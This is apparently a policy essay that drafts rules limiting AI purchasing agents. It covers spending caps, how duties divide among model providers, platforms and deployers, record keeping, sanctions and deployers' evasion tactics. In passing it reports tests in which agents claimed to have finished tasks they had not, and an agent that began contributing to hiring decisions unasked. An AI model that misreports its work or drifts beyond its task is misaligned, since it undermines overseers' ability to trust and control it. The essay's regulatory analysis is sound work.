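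Someone would still have to distinguish the agent's oak from oak that people bought, perhaps by assuming that the workshop uses the oldest boards first. An optimistic sales forecast could also overstate what the task requires. The regulator could compare past forecasts with what the workshop used and reduce the next allowance if the company had regularly overestimated.

These replies work less well for data. Once the agent has passed 9,800 price records to the sales department, deleting its own copy doesn't undo the transfer. The objection is also strong for businesses that exist to acquire things, such as investment funds and property developers. For them, any limit on what agents obtain is partly a limit on growth, and a regulator would need to justify it separately, for example by showing a danger to the market, as with position limits.

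### Whether this comes closer to ambition

This rule directly measures what an agent gathers while doing its task, rather than dollars or days. Because what an agent gathers is part of its ambition, the rule comes closer in this respect to measuring ambition than the other four bounds do. It would also detect some differences that they miss. The two test agents buy the same timber, but the one that searches until its budget is gone keeps about 9,800 more price records per term than the task needs, while the other keeps almost no extra records.

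That difference disappears if the agent deletes each quote after reading it, even though the sawmills would still have answered about 10,300 requests. Net acquisition is a poor measure of effort, so the written price target is still the better way to limit how hard an agent searches.

A cap also works differently from the researchers' penalties. AUP penalizes the agent for every extra gain, which gives it a reason to stop early, whereas a $30,000 cap puts no penalty on surplus oak below that amount. A regulator could come closer to AUP by charging the deployer a monthly fee of, say, 2% of the surplus, or $900 on $45,000 of oak. The fee would give the company a reason to hold less stock, but it would affect the agent's choices only if the company included it in the costs the agent considers.

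## Dividing duties among model providers, platforms and deployers

The clauses drafted so far require the deployer to define the task, the agent platform to enforce the weekly cap, and the payment provider to keep the running total. If the agent still orders $150,000 of oak in a week, each company could blame another, so the drafter has to specify which company is responsible for each limit.

### What each company can see

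IMDA describes six roles in what it calls the agentic AI value chain. Three are the model provider, agent platform and deployer. The others are system providers, which produce the finished agent; tooling providers, which supply the services it calls; and end users, who work with it. The furniture maker's agent platform is also its system provider, and the payment company fits best as a tooling provider.

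Each company would see a different part of the $150,000 week. The furniture maker knows that a hotel has cancelled half its chairs, so the workshop doesn't need the oak. The platform sees every order, the permission for it and the total, but knows nothing about the hotel. The model provider processes the agent's text. It might notice that agents at hundreds of companies began over-ordering on the day it released an update, but it can't tell whether a manager approved the orders. The payment company sees card payments but not the invoices due next month. Each sawmill sees only its own orders.

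Duties are even harder to divide when an agent calls another company's tool or agent while it is running. Srinivasan (2026) points out that no single company can then see the whole chain of decisions, and that a deployer may not know which other agents worked on its behalf.

IMDA holds deployers accountable for what their agents do. It advises them to divide duties by contract, and to ask suppliers for digital keys limited to particular uses, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls. A deployer that can't get these should consider another supplier or give the agent less to do. A bank can insist on such terms, but a furniture maker usually has to accept the platform's standard contract. This is a reason to put some of the duties in law.

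### Choosing who should bear a duty

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, often called the cheapest cost avoider. *AI Agents & Liability* similarly asks who is best able to prevent the harm an agent causes.

Suppose overspending by agents costs each deployer an average of $1,000 a year. A furniture maker could build its own spending check for $2,000 a year, but that is more than it could expect to save. A platform with 1,000 deployers could build one check for $50,000, or $50 per deployer. Surplus stock is better checked by the deployer. A manager who spends an hour a month comparing orders with what is in the warehouse costs the company about $360 a year, while the platform would have to send someone to every workshop to do the same.

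Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later refined the test to look for the party best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. A duty-holder therefore needs both knowledge and control. The furniture maker knows it has too much oak but can't rewrite the platform's software, while the platform can refuse an order but can't judge whether the workshop needs it. Control matters more for a hard limit, which is why the SEC gave brokers exclusive control of their checks.

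Ability to pay matters too. Someone could set up a company with $5,000 in the bank to run an agent, and a $100,000 fine would hardly worry its owner. Compulsory insurance would help, but Nannini and colleagues report that traditional insurers are withdrawing AI coverage through broad exclusions, while specialist insurers cover only narrow risks. But making the richest company liable for everything would be a mistake, because if a model provider paid for every surplus plank, furniture makers would have little reason to check their warehouses.

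Some duties should also apply whatever the contract says. A platform with a strong bargaining position could require its customers to reimburse every fine, leaving it no reason to prevent violations. The law should void such terms for penalties but let companies agree on how to share other losses. It should treat disclaimers similarly. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German case in which the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. A platform could try the same defence by telling deployers to check every order.

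### One lead for each bound

The matrix gives each bound one lead duty-holder. The regulator can penalise the lead whenever the agent breaches that bound, without first working out which company caused the failure. The other companies answer only for their own supporting duties.

| Bound | Model provider | Agent platform | Deployer | Tool and payment companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Disclose how often the model strays from instructions | Turn the written scope into permissions | **Lead:** write the scope and correct any permission that exceeds it | Refuse acts outside a scope they can read |
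| Spending | Warn of updates that could change how agents buy | **Lead:** refuse orders above the cap | List every account and payment method | Refuse payments above the mandate |
| Time | Announce new model versions | **Lead:** end the permission on time | Record a reason for each renewal | Reject expired credentials |
| Autonomy | Disclose which risky actions the model tends to take without asking | Hold orders for approval and plant test errors | **Lead:** appoint competent reviewers and give them time | Ask for a person when an order doesn't clearly fit |
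| Effects | Disclose any tendency to gather data or accounts | Count what passes through the agent's credentials | **Lead:** document what the task requires and stay within it | Close accounts the agent no longer needs |

The platform has primary responsibility for numerical limits that software can enforce, while the deployer has primary responsibility for decisions that require knowledge of the business. In the $150,000 week, the platform would pay the penalty for exceeding the spending cap unless it proved that the furniture maker had hidden a second payment card. The furniture maker would then pay a penalty for failing to list the card. If the agent had instead bought $110,000 of unneeded oak, it would have stayed within the cap, and only the furniture maker would have to explain the surplus.

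The model provider leads on none of the five, because it doesn't know what limits each deployer has set. Its supporting duties still matter, because one faulty update can affect thousands of deployers at once and only the model provider can test for the fault before release. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives a similar example from a hospital. A supplier improves a system that scores patients' risk before surgery. Another company's system uses those scores to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. That second system may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it.

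The party with lead responsibility for each duty may need to change as agents need less supervision. The think tank interface cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. By analogy, a platform that sells an agent as safe to run without approvals could take over lead responsibility for autonomy.

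### How EU law divides the work

The AI Act gives separate duties to providers of general-purpose models, providers of high-risk systems and deployers. Model providers must document their models for companies that build on them. Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

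A deployer can become a provider without selling anything. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens if the deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Only the provision on names and trademarks mentions that a contract can allocate the duties differently. Schnurr works through several cases that show how uncertain the boundary is.

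| What the company does | Does it become a provider? |
|---|---|
| Builds a tool on a general-purpose AI system to rank CVs | Yes, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose |
| Extends a high-risk tool for screening applicants to staff promotions, with new data and video analysis | Probably, if the original assessment didn't anticipate the changes |
| Lets personnel staff summarise CVs with a general assistant while they rank candidates themselves | Unclear |
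| Connects a general agent to its systems, and the agent begins contributing to hiring decisions unasked | Unclear, because nobody chose that purpose |

Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems. The paper appeared in a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in who bears these duties. The fourth case is a good argument for hard limits on an agent's task, because the furniture maker's agent can't drift into hiring if it can't open personnel files.

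When a deployer becomes a provider, the original provider has to cooperate with it. Under the text as amended in July 2026, this includes handing over documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving technical access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Nannini and colleagues explain that a platform would want to specify this because it can't predict what its customers will do, so it must either exclude uses such as hiring and credit or design for the strictest rules it can foresee. A furniture maker that ignored the exclusion and used the agent to rank carpenters would have a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needed to perform them. This is harsh on the company, although it does discourage the misuse.

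Suppliers to high-risk systems have a separate duty to agree in writing on the information and help they will give. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and make breaches punishable. The final Article 25 covers suppliers of AI models. Nannini and colleagues note that a written agreement requires an existing relationship, which can't exist if an agent finds a new tool while running. The companies behind such tools fall almost entirely outside the Act. A rule that allows only tools on an approved list would at least ensure that each tool has a supplier who can sign the agreement.

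The Act also fits cloud and model platforms poorly. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, observes that the Act "barely contemplates" them, although they could be central to monitoring risk. In the matrix, the agent platform has lead responsibility for two of the five bounds.

### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable, so an injured person must prove that a defect caused the damage but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract, and a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

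The Directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses or if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Nannini and colleagues expect a breach of the AI Act's requirements to be strong evidence of a defect. Those requirements apply only to high-risk systems, so they won't help anyone suing over the furniture maker's purchasing agent.

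Most failures of a spending or stock limit would fall outside the Directive anyway. It compensates individuals for injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for business, and the loss of non-professional data. If a defective agent ordered weak hinges and a fold-down bed injured a hotel guest as a result, the guest might have a claim against the agent's manufacturer as well as the bed's. A sawmill that wasted a week answering 2,400 requests for quotes would have no claim. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a client who loses money after an agent relies on outdated financial data, but that client's claim looks doubtful because the Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

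In October 2025, the EU formally withdrew a proposed second law on AI liability, which would have made fault easier to prove. Claims for financial loss therefore depend mainly on contracts and 27 national legal systems. A drafter who wants a binding spending cap has to write the penalty for exceeding it into the rule.

### The gap in American law

American law has no equivalent division of duties. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published in the online journal Just Security in December, that essential liability gaps remain, especially for model developers. Weil (2026) makes a related argument in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, published there in October, and proposes three changes to hold AI companies accountable for their systems.

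Assigning liability is difficult partly because of what a victim must prove. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they regard AI as socially useful. A victim would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while norms of reasonable practice are still emerging. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who has sued AI companies several times, is more optimistic and thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can handle much of the problem.

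The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests a seller could face a claim for failing to warn deployers about foreseeable risks of autonomous operation. Courts might also ask whether the deployer took reasonable care in choosing its supplier. Either issue could lead to a long argument about who should have known what. California's AB 316 rules out blaming the AI, but Srinivasan notes it doesn't specify which company loses that defence when three companies' systems interact. A duty matrix would answer that question for breaches of a limit. It would also help in negligence cases, since a company's failure to perform a duty the law assigns it is useful evidence of carelessness.

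American negligence law also often excludes purely financial losses, so neither system would help the sawmill much. Regulators in both systems would need the power to enforce a cap on quotes without waiting for a victim to sue.

### Which records to keep

A regulator can prove a breach only from records, and the agent's own account isn't reliable enough. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed they had not. They also warn that a log detailed enough to reconstruct every decision could become surveillance that violates data-protection law. Dividing the records among several companies reduces this danger and leaves each record with the company that creates it.

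| Record | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempted action, the permission used and the result, including refusals | Agent platform | Two years |
| Approvals, limits and every change to them | Agent platform | Two years |
| Written objective, task scope, documented needs and reasons for renewal | Deployer | Two years after the permission ends |
| Full text of prompts and messages | Deployer | Six months |
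| Model versions, release dates and known failures | Model provider | Two years after it withdraws the version |
| Payments authorised and refused | Payment provider | Two years |

Two years would cover twelve consecutive 30-day terms and leave the regulator about a year to investigate. Messages contain the most personal information, so the table uses the AI Act's six-month minimum for deployers' logs. The clause could read:

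> Each company must keep the records assigned to it in the table. The agent platform must take its records from the systems on which the agent acts, and must not rely on the agent's reports. It must keep a digital fingerprint of each prompt and message. A company that receives notice of an investigation must keep all relevant records until the investigation ends. In proceedings for a civil penalty, the regulator must prove that the agent exceeded a limit or that a company failed to perform a duty. A company that relies on an exception must prove that it applies. If a company does not produce a record that it had to keep, the court must presume that the record would have shown a breach by that company, unless the company proves otherwise.

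A digital fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a text. Changing even one letter changes the code, so an inspector can use the platform's list of codes to check whether the furniture maker has altered a message or whether one is missing. The platform doesn't need to store the messages themselves.

The presumption prevents a company from benefiting from losing an incriminating log. It applies only against the company that had to keep the record, so if the platform loses Tuesday's orders, the furniture maker isn't penalized. The company with the evidence also has to prove any exception, so the furniture maker would have to show why its workshop needed an extra $45,000 of oak. These rules suit civil penalties better than criminal charges, because courts are much more reluctant to make a criminal defendant prove innocence.

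### Sanctions and a safe harbour

A fine has to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. The furniture maker's more persistent agent saves it $1,240 a week, or about $64,000 a year, so ignoring a cap on quotes would be profitable. If the regulator caught one violator in ten, the fine would have to exceed about $645,000 to remove the gain on average, which could close a small company. Automatic reports from platforms could allow smaller fines by raising the chance of catching a violator. If that chance rose to one in two, a fine of about $129,000 would be enough.

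The regulator should also have sanctions that restrict the agent itself. It could lower the weekly cap after a first breach, require approval for every order after a second, and order the platform to cancel the agent's credentials after a third. These sanctions would work even against a deployer that could not pay a fine. If a platform let through orders above the cap, the regulator could fine it and take the fees it earned on those orders.

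Penalties should fall on the company instead of the employee who clicked "approve". Nannini and colleagues cite a warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing. Larger companies can divide responsibility for an agent among several people, while one manager at the furniture maker may have all of it. In one of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore makes separate people responsible for whether an agent suits its purpose, what risks it creates, how developers build it, and whether its drafts are accurate.

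A safe harbour would protect companies from penalties if they took specified precautions. The EU's presumption of conformity for companies that follow harmonised standards is a close precedent. Small deployers would benefit most, because they can't afford a lawyer to predict what a court will consider adequate. A safe harbour might also bring insurers back. Nannini and colleagues cite research finding that insurers can't price a risk until they can predict how compliance affects liability.

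The objection is that companies stop improving once they reach the safe harbour, even if everyone knows the precautions have become inadequate. The *T.J. Hooper* court avoided this by refusing to treat common practice as a complete defence. A narrow safe harbour could protect against penalties while leaving compensation to the courts:

> A deployer is not liable to a penalty for a breach if it used a platform that the regulator has approved, gave the platform accurate information, performed its own duties under this rule, and reported the breach within five business days of discovering it. This protection does not affect any claim for compensation. It does not apply if the deployer knew that a control was not working. The regulator shall review the conditions for approval every two years.

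The clause mainly protects a careful furniture maker from a fault in someone else's software. The furniture maker would lose this protection if it failed to document its needs or appointed reviewers who never looked at the orders, because documentation and review are the deployer's own duties.

### A few large platforms or thousands of deployers

Platforms are much easier to police than deployers. Suppose 50,000 companies use purchasing agents that run on 20 platforms. A regulator with 100 inspectors, each making 50 visits a year, would reach each deployer once a decade. Five of those inspectors could visit all 20 platforms every month.

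But duties on platforms favour large ones. If the required controls, audits and records cost $500,000 a year, a platform with 10,000 deployers pays $50 per deployer and a platform with 100 pays $5,000. New platforms might never get started. American politicians already worry about control over access to agents. Senator Warner's bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

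The regulator could help small platforms by publishing free software for checking limits and auditing them less often. It should not exempt them from the hard limits, because deployers that wanted looser limits would move to them. It could also require every platform to export a customer's permissions, limits and order history in a standard format, so that the furniture maker could change platforms easily. The new platform would need the last seven days of orders in any case, because without them switching would reset the $120,000 cap.

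Surveillance is harder to avoid. A platform has to read an order's price to decide whether to refuse the order, and over time it would learn what thousands of workshops pay for oak. It could sell that information to sawmills or use it to open its own timber business. The law can forbid both, and can require the regulator to name a deployer and a period whenever it asks for records. Placing duties on model providers would create a greater risk, because providers would have to examine the text of everyone who uses their models, including people who have no agent, to enforce a deployer's limits.

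Deployers would need less outside monitoring, and only they know why they are buying. But a five-person workshop is unlikely to study a long rule about AI agents, and an inspector may never visit. The matrix is meant to keep the deployer's duties manageable by limiting them to a written scope, competent reviewers and a record of what the task requires. The platform can supply forms for all three, although a form filled in by the platform would not be evidence of what the deployer knew.

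The division fails when there is no platform. A company can download an open model, run an agent on its own computers and give it a company card. That company would have to take on the platform's duties as well as its own, and its payment company and suppliers would be the only outsiders able to refuse an order. The FCA has warned technology providers that what they call their role doesn't determine which rules apply.

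## Testing the draft against deployers who comply only in form

Under the current draft, a company can run its own agent because the platforms' limits are too tight, split a large order, or open a second agent account when the first reaches its cap, all without breaking any clause. The drafter should test the draft against these arrangements before the rule takes effect, because some deployers' lawyers will try them once it does.

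### How companies avoid rules without breaking them

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan's *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991) describes creative compliance, in which companies and their advisers use the exact wording of a rule to escape its control. Many of its examples come from company accounts. British law in the 1980s required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in the group's accounts, and it defined a subsidiary largely by share ownership and control of the board. Some companies therefore kept debt out of the accounts by borrowing through businesses they controlled in other ways. Parliament widened the definition in 1989. McBarnet and Whelan doubted that appealing to the spirit of the law would end the problem, because businesses press regulators for certainty and each clarification becomes another rule to work around.

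Finance scholars call a similar practice regulatory arbitrage. The law professor Victor Fleischer describes it as exploiting a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment (abstract reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer*, 2010). The furniture maker gets the same oak from one $18,000 order as from four $4,500 orders, but only the single order needs a manager's approval. Choosing the more favourably treated form isn't always an abuse, since governments sometimes want people to choose it, as with tax relief on pensions. In *The Law of Two Prices*, Partnoy (2019) considers when transactions should receive favourable regulatory treatment.

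Companies that comply only in form tend to use the same few methods: they split a transaction, relabel it, keep renewing a short permission, shift the activity to an affiliate or another country, or add a person whose role is nominal. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* gives two examples. Uber structured its business so that its drivers would not count as employees, and Facebook changed its terms so that less of its users' data would fall under European privacy law.

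### Cash deposits, diesel cars and French employers

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, as The Federal Criminal Attorneys' *Title 31 U.S. Code 5324* explains. Someone with $18,000 could avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, so Congress made this a crime, known as structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* requires that the person act "for the purpose of evading" the reports. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison, or ten if the person also breaks another federal law or the deposits are part of a pattern of illegal activity worth over $100,000 in a year.

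Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went to several banks and bought a cheque for less than $10,000 at each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury had not been required to find that he knew it was illegal to split up transactions to avoid reporting, which is called structuring. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant intended to avoid reporting.

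The ban also hurt people whose money was lawful. The US Treasury's Inspector General for Tax Administration reported in 2017 that about nine in ten of the structuring seizures it sampled involved money from lawful sources. The government emptied some small businesses' accounts because of a pattern of deposits, and in 2019 Congress restricted such seizures.

A company that knows how a regulator will test its product can make the product comply only during the test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that about 482,000 cars in the United States were affected. The Clean Air Act prohibits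 such software, so this went beyond creative compliance.

According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, Volkswagen admitted the practice after regulators demanded an explanation for high emissions that researchers had measured. EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* lists a settlement of up to $14.7 billion in 2016 and penalties of $4.3 billion in 2017. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act* reports that the agency also added tests designed to look for such software. A furniture maker could similarly mislead an inspector by putting its most careful reviewers on duty whenever an inspection is due. Inspectors should therefore arrive unannounced and compare that day's approvals with those from the previous six months.

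Many French labour laws start to apply when a company has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French companies from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster just below that number, a pattern economists call bunching. They estimated that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, and put the total loss at 3.4% of national income in their main case. Staying at 49 employees is legal, but some companies appear to have under-reported their headcount. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found much less bunching in payroll records than in the figures companies had reported for tax.

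The drafter can expect bunching too. The lower spending cap for agents that buy more than five kinds of goods would encourage deployers to list exactly five, perhaps by grouping hinges, screws and handles as "metal fittings". If the cap instead fell by $10,000 for each additional kind, deployers would have much less reason to avoid listing a sixth. The platform should count the kinds from product codes, since the deployer has a reason to report fewer.

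### A training threshold overtaken by better methods

A limit can also stop working when nobody is trying to avoid it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places safety and transparency duties on developers of the most advanced AI models. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. The heaviest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million.

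SB 53, which became law in California in September 2025, sets its line for frontier models at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, as California's does, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Some of the year's Claude models may have been above the line, and a developer with even one such model remains a "frontier developer". But SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report before the release of a model below the line, however capable the model is.

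Choosing another technical measure might only recreate the problem in another form. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, one of which is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might create new safety risks.

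California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the state's Department of Technology to review which developers the law covers by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update its definition by regulation every year. In November 2026, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*. The EU's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a general-purpose model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, but the European Commission can change that figure and can also designate a model below it.

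A clause for purchasing agents could let the regulator update the numbers within limits:

> The regulator may change a figure in this rule once a year, by no more than 25%. It shall publish its evidence, allow 60 days for comments and give deployers 90 days to comply.

A 25% limit on annual changes would probably work for the $5,000 approval threshold, which only has to keep up with prices. It fails for a cap on computing. If the computing needed for a given search halves every year, after three years the agent will need an eighth of the original amount. Three cuts of 25% would leave the cap at 42% of its starting level, more than three times what the agent needs. The clause should allow changes of up to 50% a year for limits on computing, running time and quotes.

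### One order of $18,000 or four of $4,500

Four orders of $4,500 need no approval, provided the company can cancel them free of charge. A rule that adds up everything the agent orders from the same supplier in seven days could close this gap, but it could also require approval for most routine orders. If the furniture maker spends $100,000 a week with six suppliers, each receives almost $17,000 on average, and nearly all of the 40 weekly orders would need approval.

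Adding up orders for the same kind of goods works better, but the result depends on the period covered. Suppose the company buys 25 kinds of goods equally often, each order is for $2,500, and orders arrive at random. The table shows how many orders would go to a manager because the total for their kind had passed $5,000.

| Period for adding up orders | Ordinary orders held each week | Time needed to place the four oak orders without approval |
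|---|---|---|
| Seven days | About 19 | Just over three weeks |
| 48 hours | About 3 | Just over six days |

The longer period makes evasion slower but sends almost half of ordinary orders to a manager, who may stop reading them carefully. The shorter one is the better choice here:

> If a deployer's agents submit multiple orders for the same kind of goods within any 48 hours, those orders count as one order for the purpose of approval.

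A patient deployer could still space the orders three days apart. The standard could also require smaller orders to be selected at random, with a probability that rises with price. Auditors use a similar method, called monetary unit sampling, to choose invoices.

> The agent platform shall also hold orders for approval at random. The chance of selection shall be the order's price divided by $18,000.

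Under this formula, a single $18,000 order always goes to a manager. If the deployer splits it into four $4,500 orders, each has a one-in-four chance of selection, so the chance that the platform selects at least one is 1 − 0.75<sup>4</sup>, or about 68%. The expected number of reviews is one either way, so splitting no longer reduces it. The company's $100,000 of weekly orders would lead to only five or six random checks. A deployer that splits the order still has a 32% chance of escaping review, so the seven-day spending cap has to remain as a backstop.

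### Five agents, then five companies

The platform clause limits what "the deployer's agent" may order in seven days. A furniture maker with five agents could argue that each has its own $120,000 limit, and spend $600,000 a week. The spending cap must count connected agents together, as the clause on net acquisition already does. SB 53 has a usable definition of an affiliate, which covers any company that controls another, is under its control, or shares a controller with it.

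> One spending limit applies to all the agents of a deployer and its affiliates. If they use several platforms, the deployer shall divide the limit among the platforms in advance.

Five agents now share one weekly limit of $120,000, and so do five subsidiaries. Suppose the owner's cousin sets up a separate buying company, whose agent orders another $120,000 of oak a week and resells it to the furniture maker at cost. The clause doesn't cover the new company because the two companies have no owner in common. Commodity regulators also count traders together if they act under an agreement, and the clause could do the same by covering "any other company whose agent buys for the deployer under an agreement or understanding".

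Those words might also catch an ordinary timber merchant with a yearly supply contract. The merchant differs from the cousin's company because it buys at its own risk and sells to other workshops. If the furniture maker stopped buying, the merchant would need another customer, while the cousin's company would probably close. The drafter could exclude any seller that makes less than half its sales to the deployer.

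Aggregation can set the limit too low for honest groups. A company with ten real workshops, each buying $100,000 of materials a week, needs $1 million a week but would have a limit of $120,000. It should be able to get a higher limit by documenting what each workshop uses. The cousin's company could not do this, because it has no workshop.

### Changing the label on the oak

A deployer can get around a definition by relabelling what it covers. The furniture maker has $550,000 of stock and a limit of $600,000. It persuades a sawmill to deliver another $200,000 of oak under a contract that leaves the sawmill as the legal owner until the carpenters use the wood. The company now holds $750,000 of stock but says that it owns only $550,000.

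Courts can respond by looking at the substance of a transaction instead of its form. The classic American case is *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares, and she wanted to sell the shares without paying the tax due on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it six days after its creation, so that the shares passed to her. Each step matched the statute's description of a tax-free reorganisation. The Supreme Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to reduce their taxes, but held that her transaction was not a reorganisation, because the new company had no business purpose and never did any business.

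A drafter can write the same idea into the definition of stock:

> Stock includes any goods held by or for the deployer if the deployer would bear most of the loss from a fall in their price.

If the company must eventually pay for the oak at today's price, the oak counts, even if someone else legally owns it. The company might then negotiate a right to return unused wood. If a return costs 40% of the price, the company still bears most of the loss from any price drop of up to 40%. If returns are free, the sawmill bears the risk, and the oak doesn't count.

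The second result shows a weakness in the clause, because oak in the furniture maker's warehouse is unavailable to other workshops even if the sawmill bears the price risk. If the limit exists to prevent hoarding, a better test is whether the sawmill can take the oak back and sell it to someone else. A court can't identify the substance of a deal without knowing what the rule is for, so the rule should state its purpose.

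### Renewals, foreign affiliates and nominal buyers

The draft requires a written review after a third consecutive term, and it treats two 30-day terms as consecutive if they are less than 60 days apart. A deployer could try to avoid the review by rotating three agents, each working for 30 days and then idle for 61, so that an agent is at work on 90 days out of 91. The draft prevents this when the agents do substantially the same work. A workshop could instead have one agent buy hardwood, another softwood and the third fittings, but then it could buy hinges during only one month in three. Few workshops would accept that to avoid a written review.

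Moving the agent abroad is harder to deal with. Suppose an affiliate in a country with no spending cap runs the agent and ships the oak to the workshop. Riles (2014) discusses the problems with making every country's law the same in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage*, and proposes using conflict of laws, the rules by which courts decide which country's law applies. The drafter can make the applicable law depend on where the goods end up. The AI Act similarly covers foreign deployers when their system's output is used in the EU.

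> This rule applies to any agent that buys goods for use in this country, wherever the agent, its platform or its deployer is located.

The affiliate could respond by selling its oak to the workshop in one large order signed by a manager. The clause should count that oak when the affiliate's agent first orders it. An inspector can't demand records from a foreign platform as easily as from a domestic one, but can count the oak that arrives and ask the furniture maker who chose it. If the company has no records, the presumption against a party that fails to produce them would apply.

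The last move is to have an employee submit orders that the agent has already prepared. The draft can close this gap with wording like that of the trading rules:

> An order counts as the agent's if software chose the goods, the seller, the quantity or the price, whoever submits the order.

This also affects an experienced buyer who asks an agent to compare three sawmills, thinks about the answer and picks the cheapest. An exception for orders that a person "independently decided to place" would protect that buyer but would also allow the nominal buyer again. Records can help to tell them apart. Someone who submits 40 orders in five minutes, never changes one and can't explain any of them is making few independent decisions. The platform could also test employees with faulty proposals, as the draft already requires for approvals. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive about a particular order,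 so the exception should depend on the employee's record over several months.

### Comparing the repairs

Deployers will also invent arrangements that nobody has foreseen. Many tax systems therefore have a general anti-avoidance clause, and one for agents might read:

> If a main purpose of an arrangement is to avoid a limit in this rule, the limit applies as if the deployer had not made the arrangement. The regulator must prove that purpose, and may do so from the pattern of the deployer's conduct. A deployer may ask in advance whether this paragraph covers a planned arrangement. If the regulator does not object within 20 working days, it may not penalise the deployer for that arrangement.

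This would cover the company that spaces its oak orders three days apart, if the regulator could show that the company used to place them together. The company might reply that its yard has room for only one load at a time. An inspector can check this by visiting the yard, and if it is true, the clause shouldn't apply.

| Repair | Fair notice to deployers | Cost to honest firms | Regulator's discretion |
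|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | Good: a deployer can do the sum | Can be high, since ordinary orders also add up | Little |
| Purpose-based clause | Poor without advance answers | Low for routine business, high for unusual deals | Considerable |
| Substance over form | Moderate, and better as courts decide more cases | Moderate: someone must study what each contract does | Some, though courts have the last word |
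| Limits a regulator can update | Good if changes come with a notice period | The cost of adjusting systems after each change | Considerable, unless the law restricts each change |

The standard should rely mainly on aggregation rules, because software can apply them before an order is sent. The number of orders they hold depends heavily on their details, as the difference between 19 held orders and three shows, so a regulator should test them on real order histories first. A platform can't calculate a motive, so a purpose-based clause can only be applied after the order has been sent.

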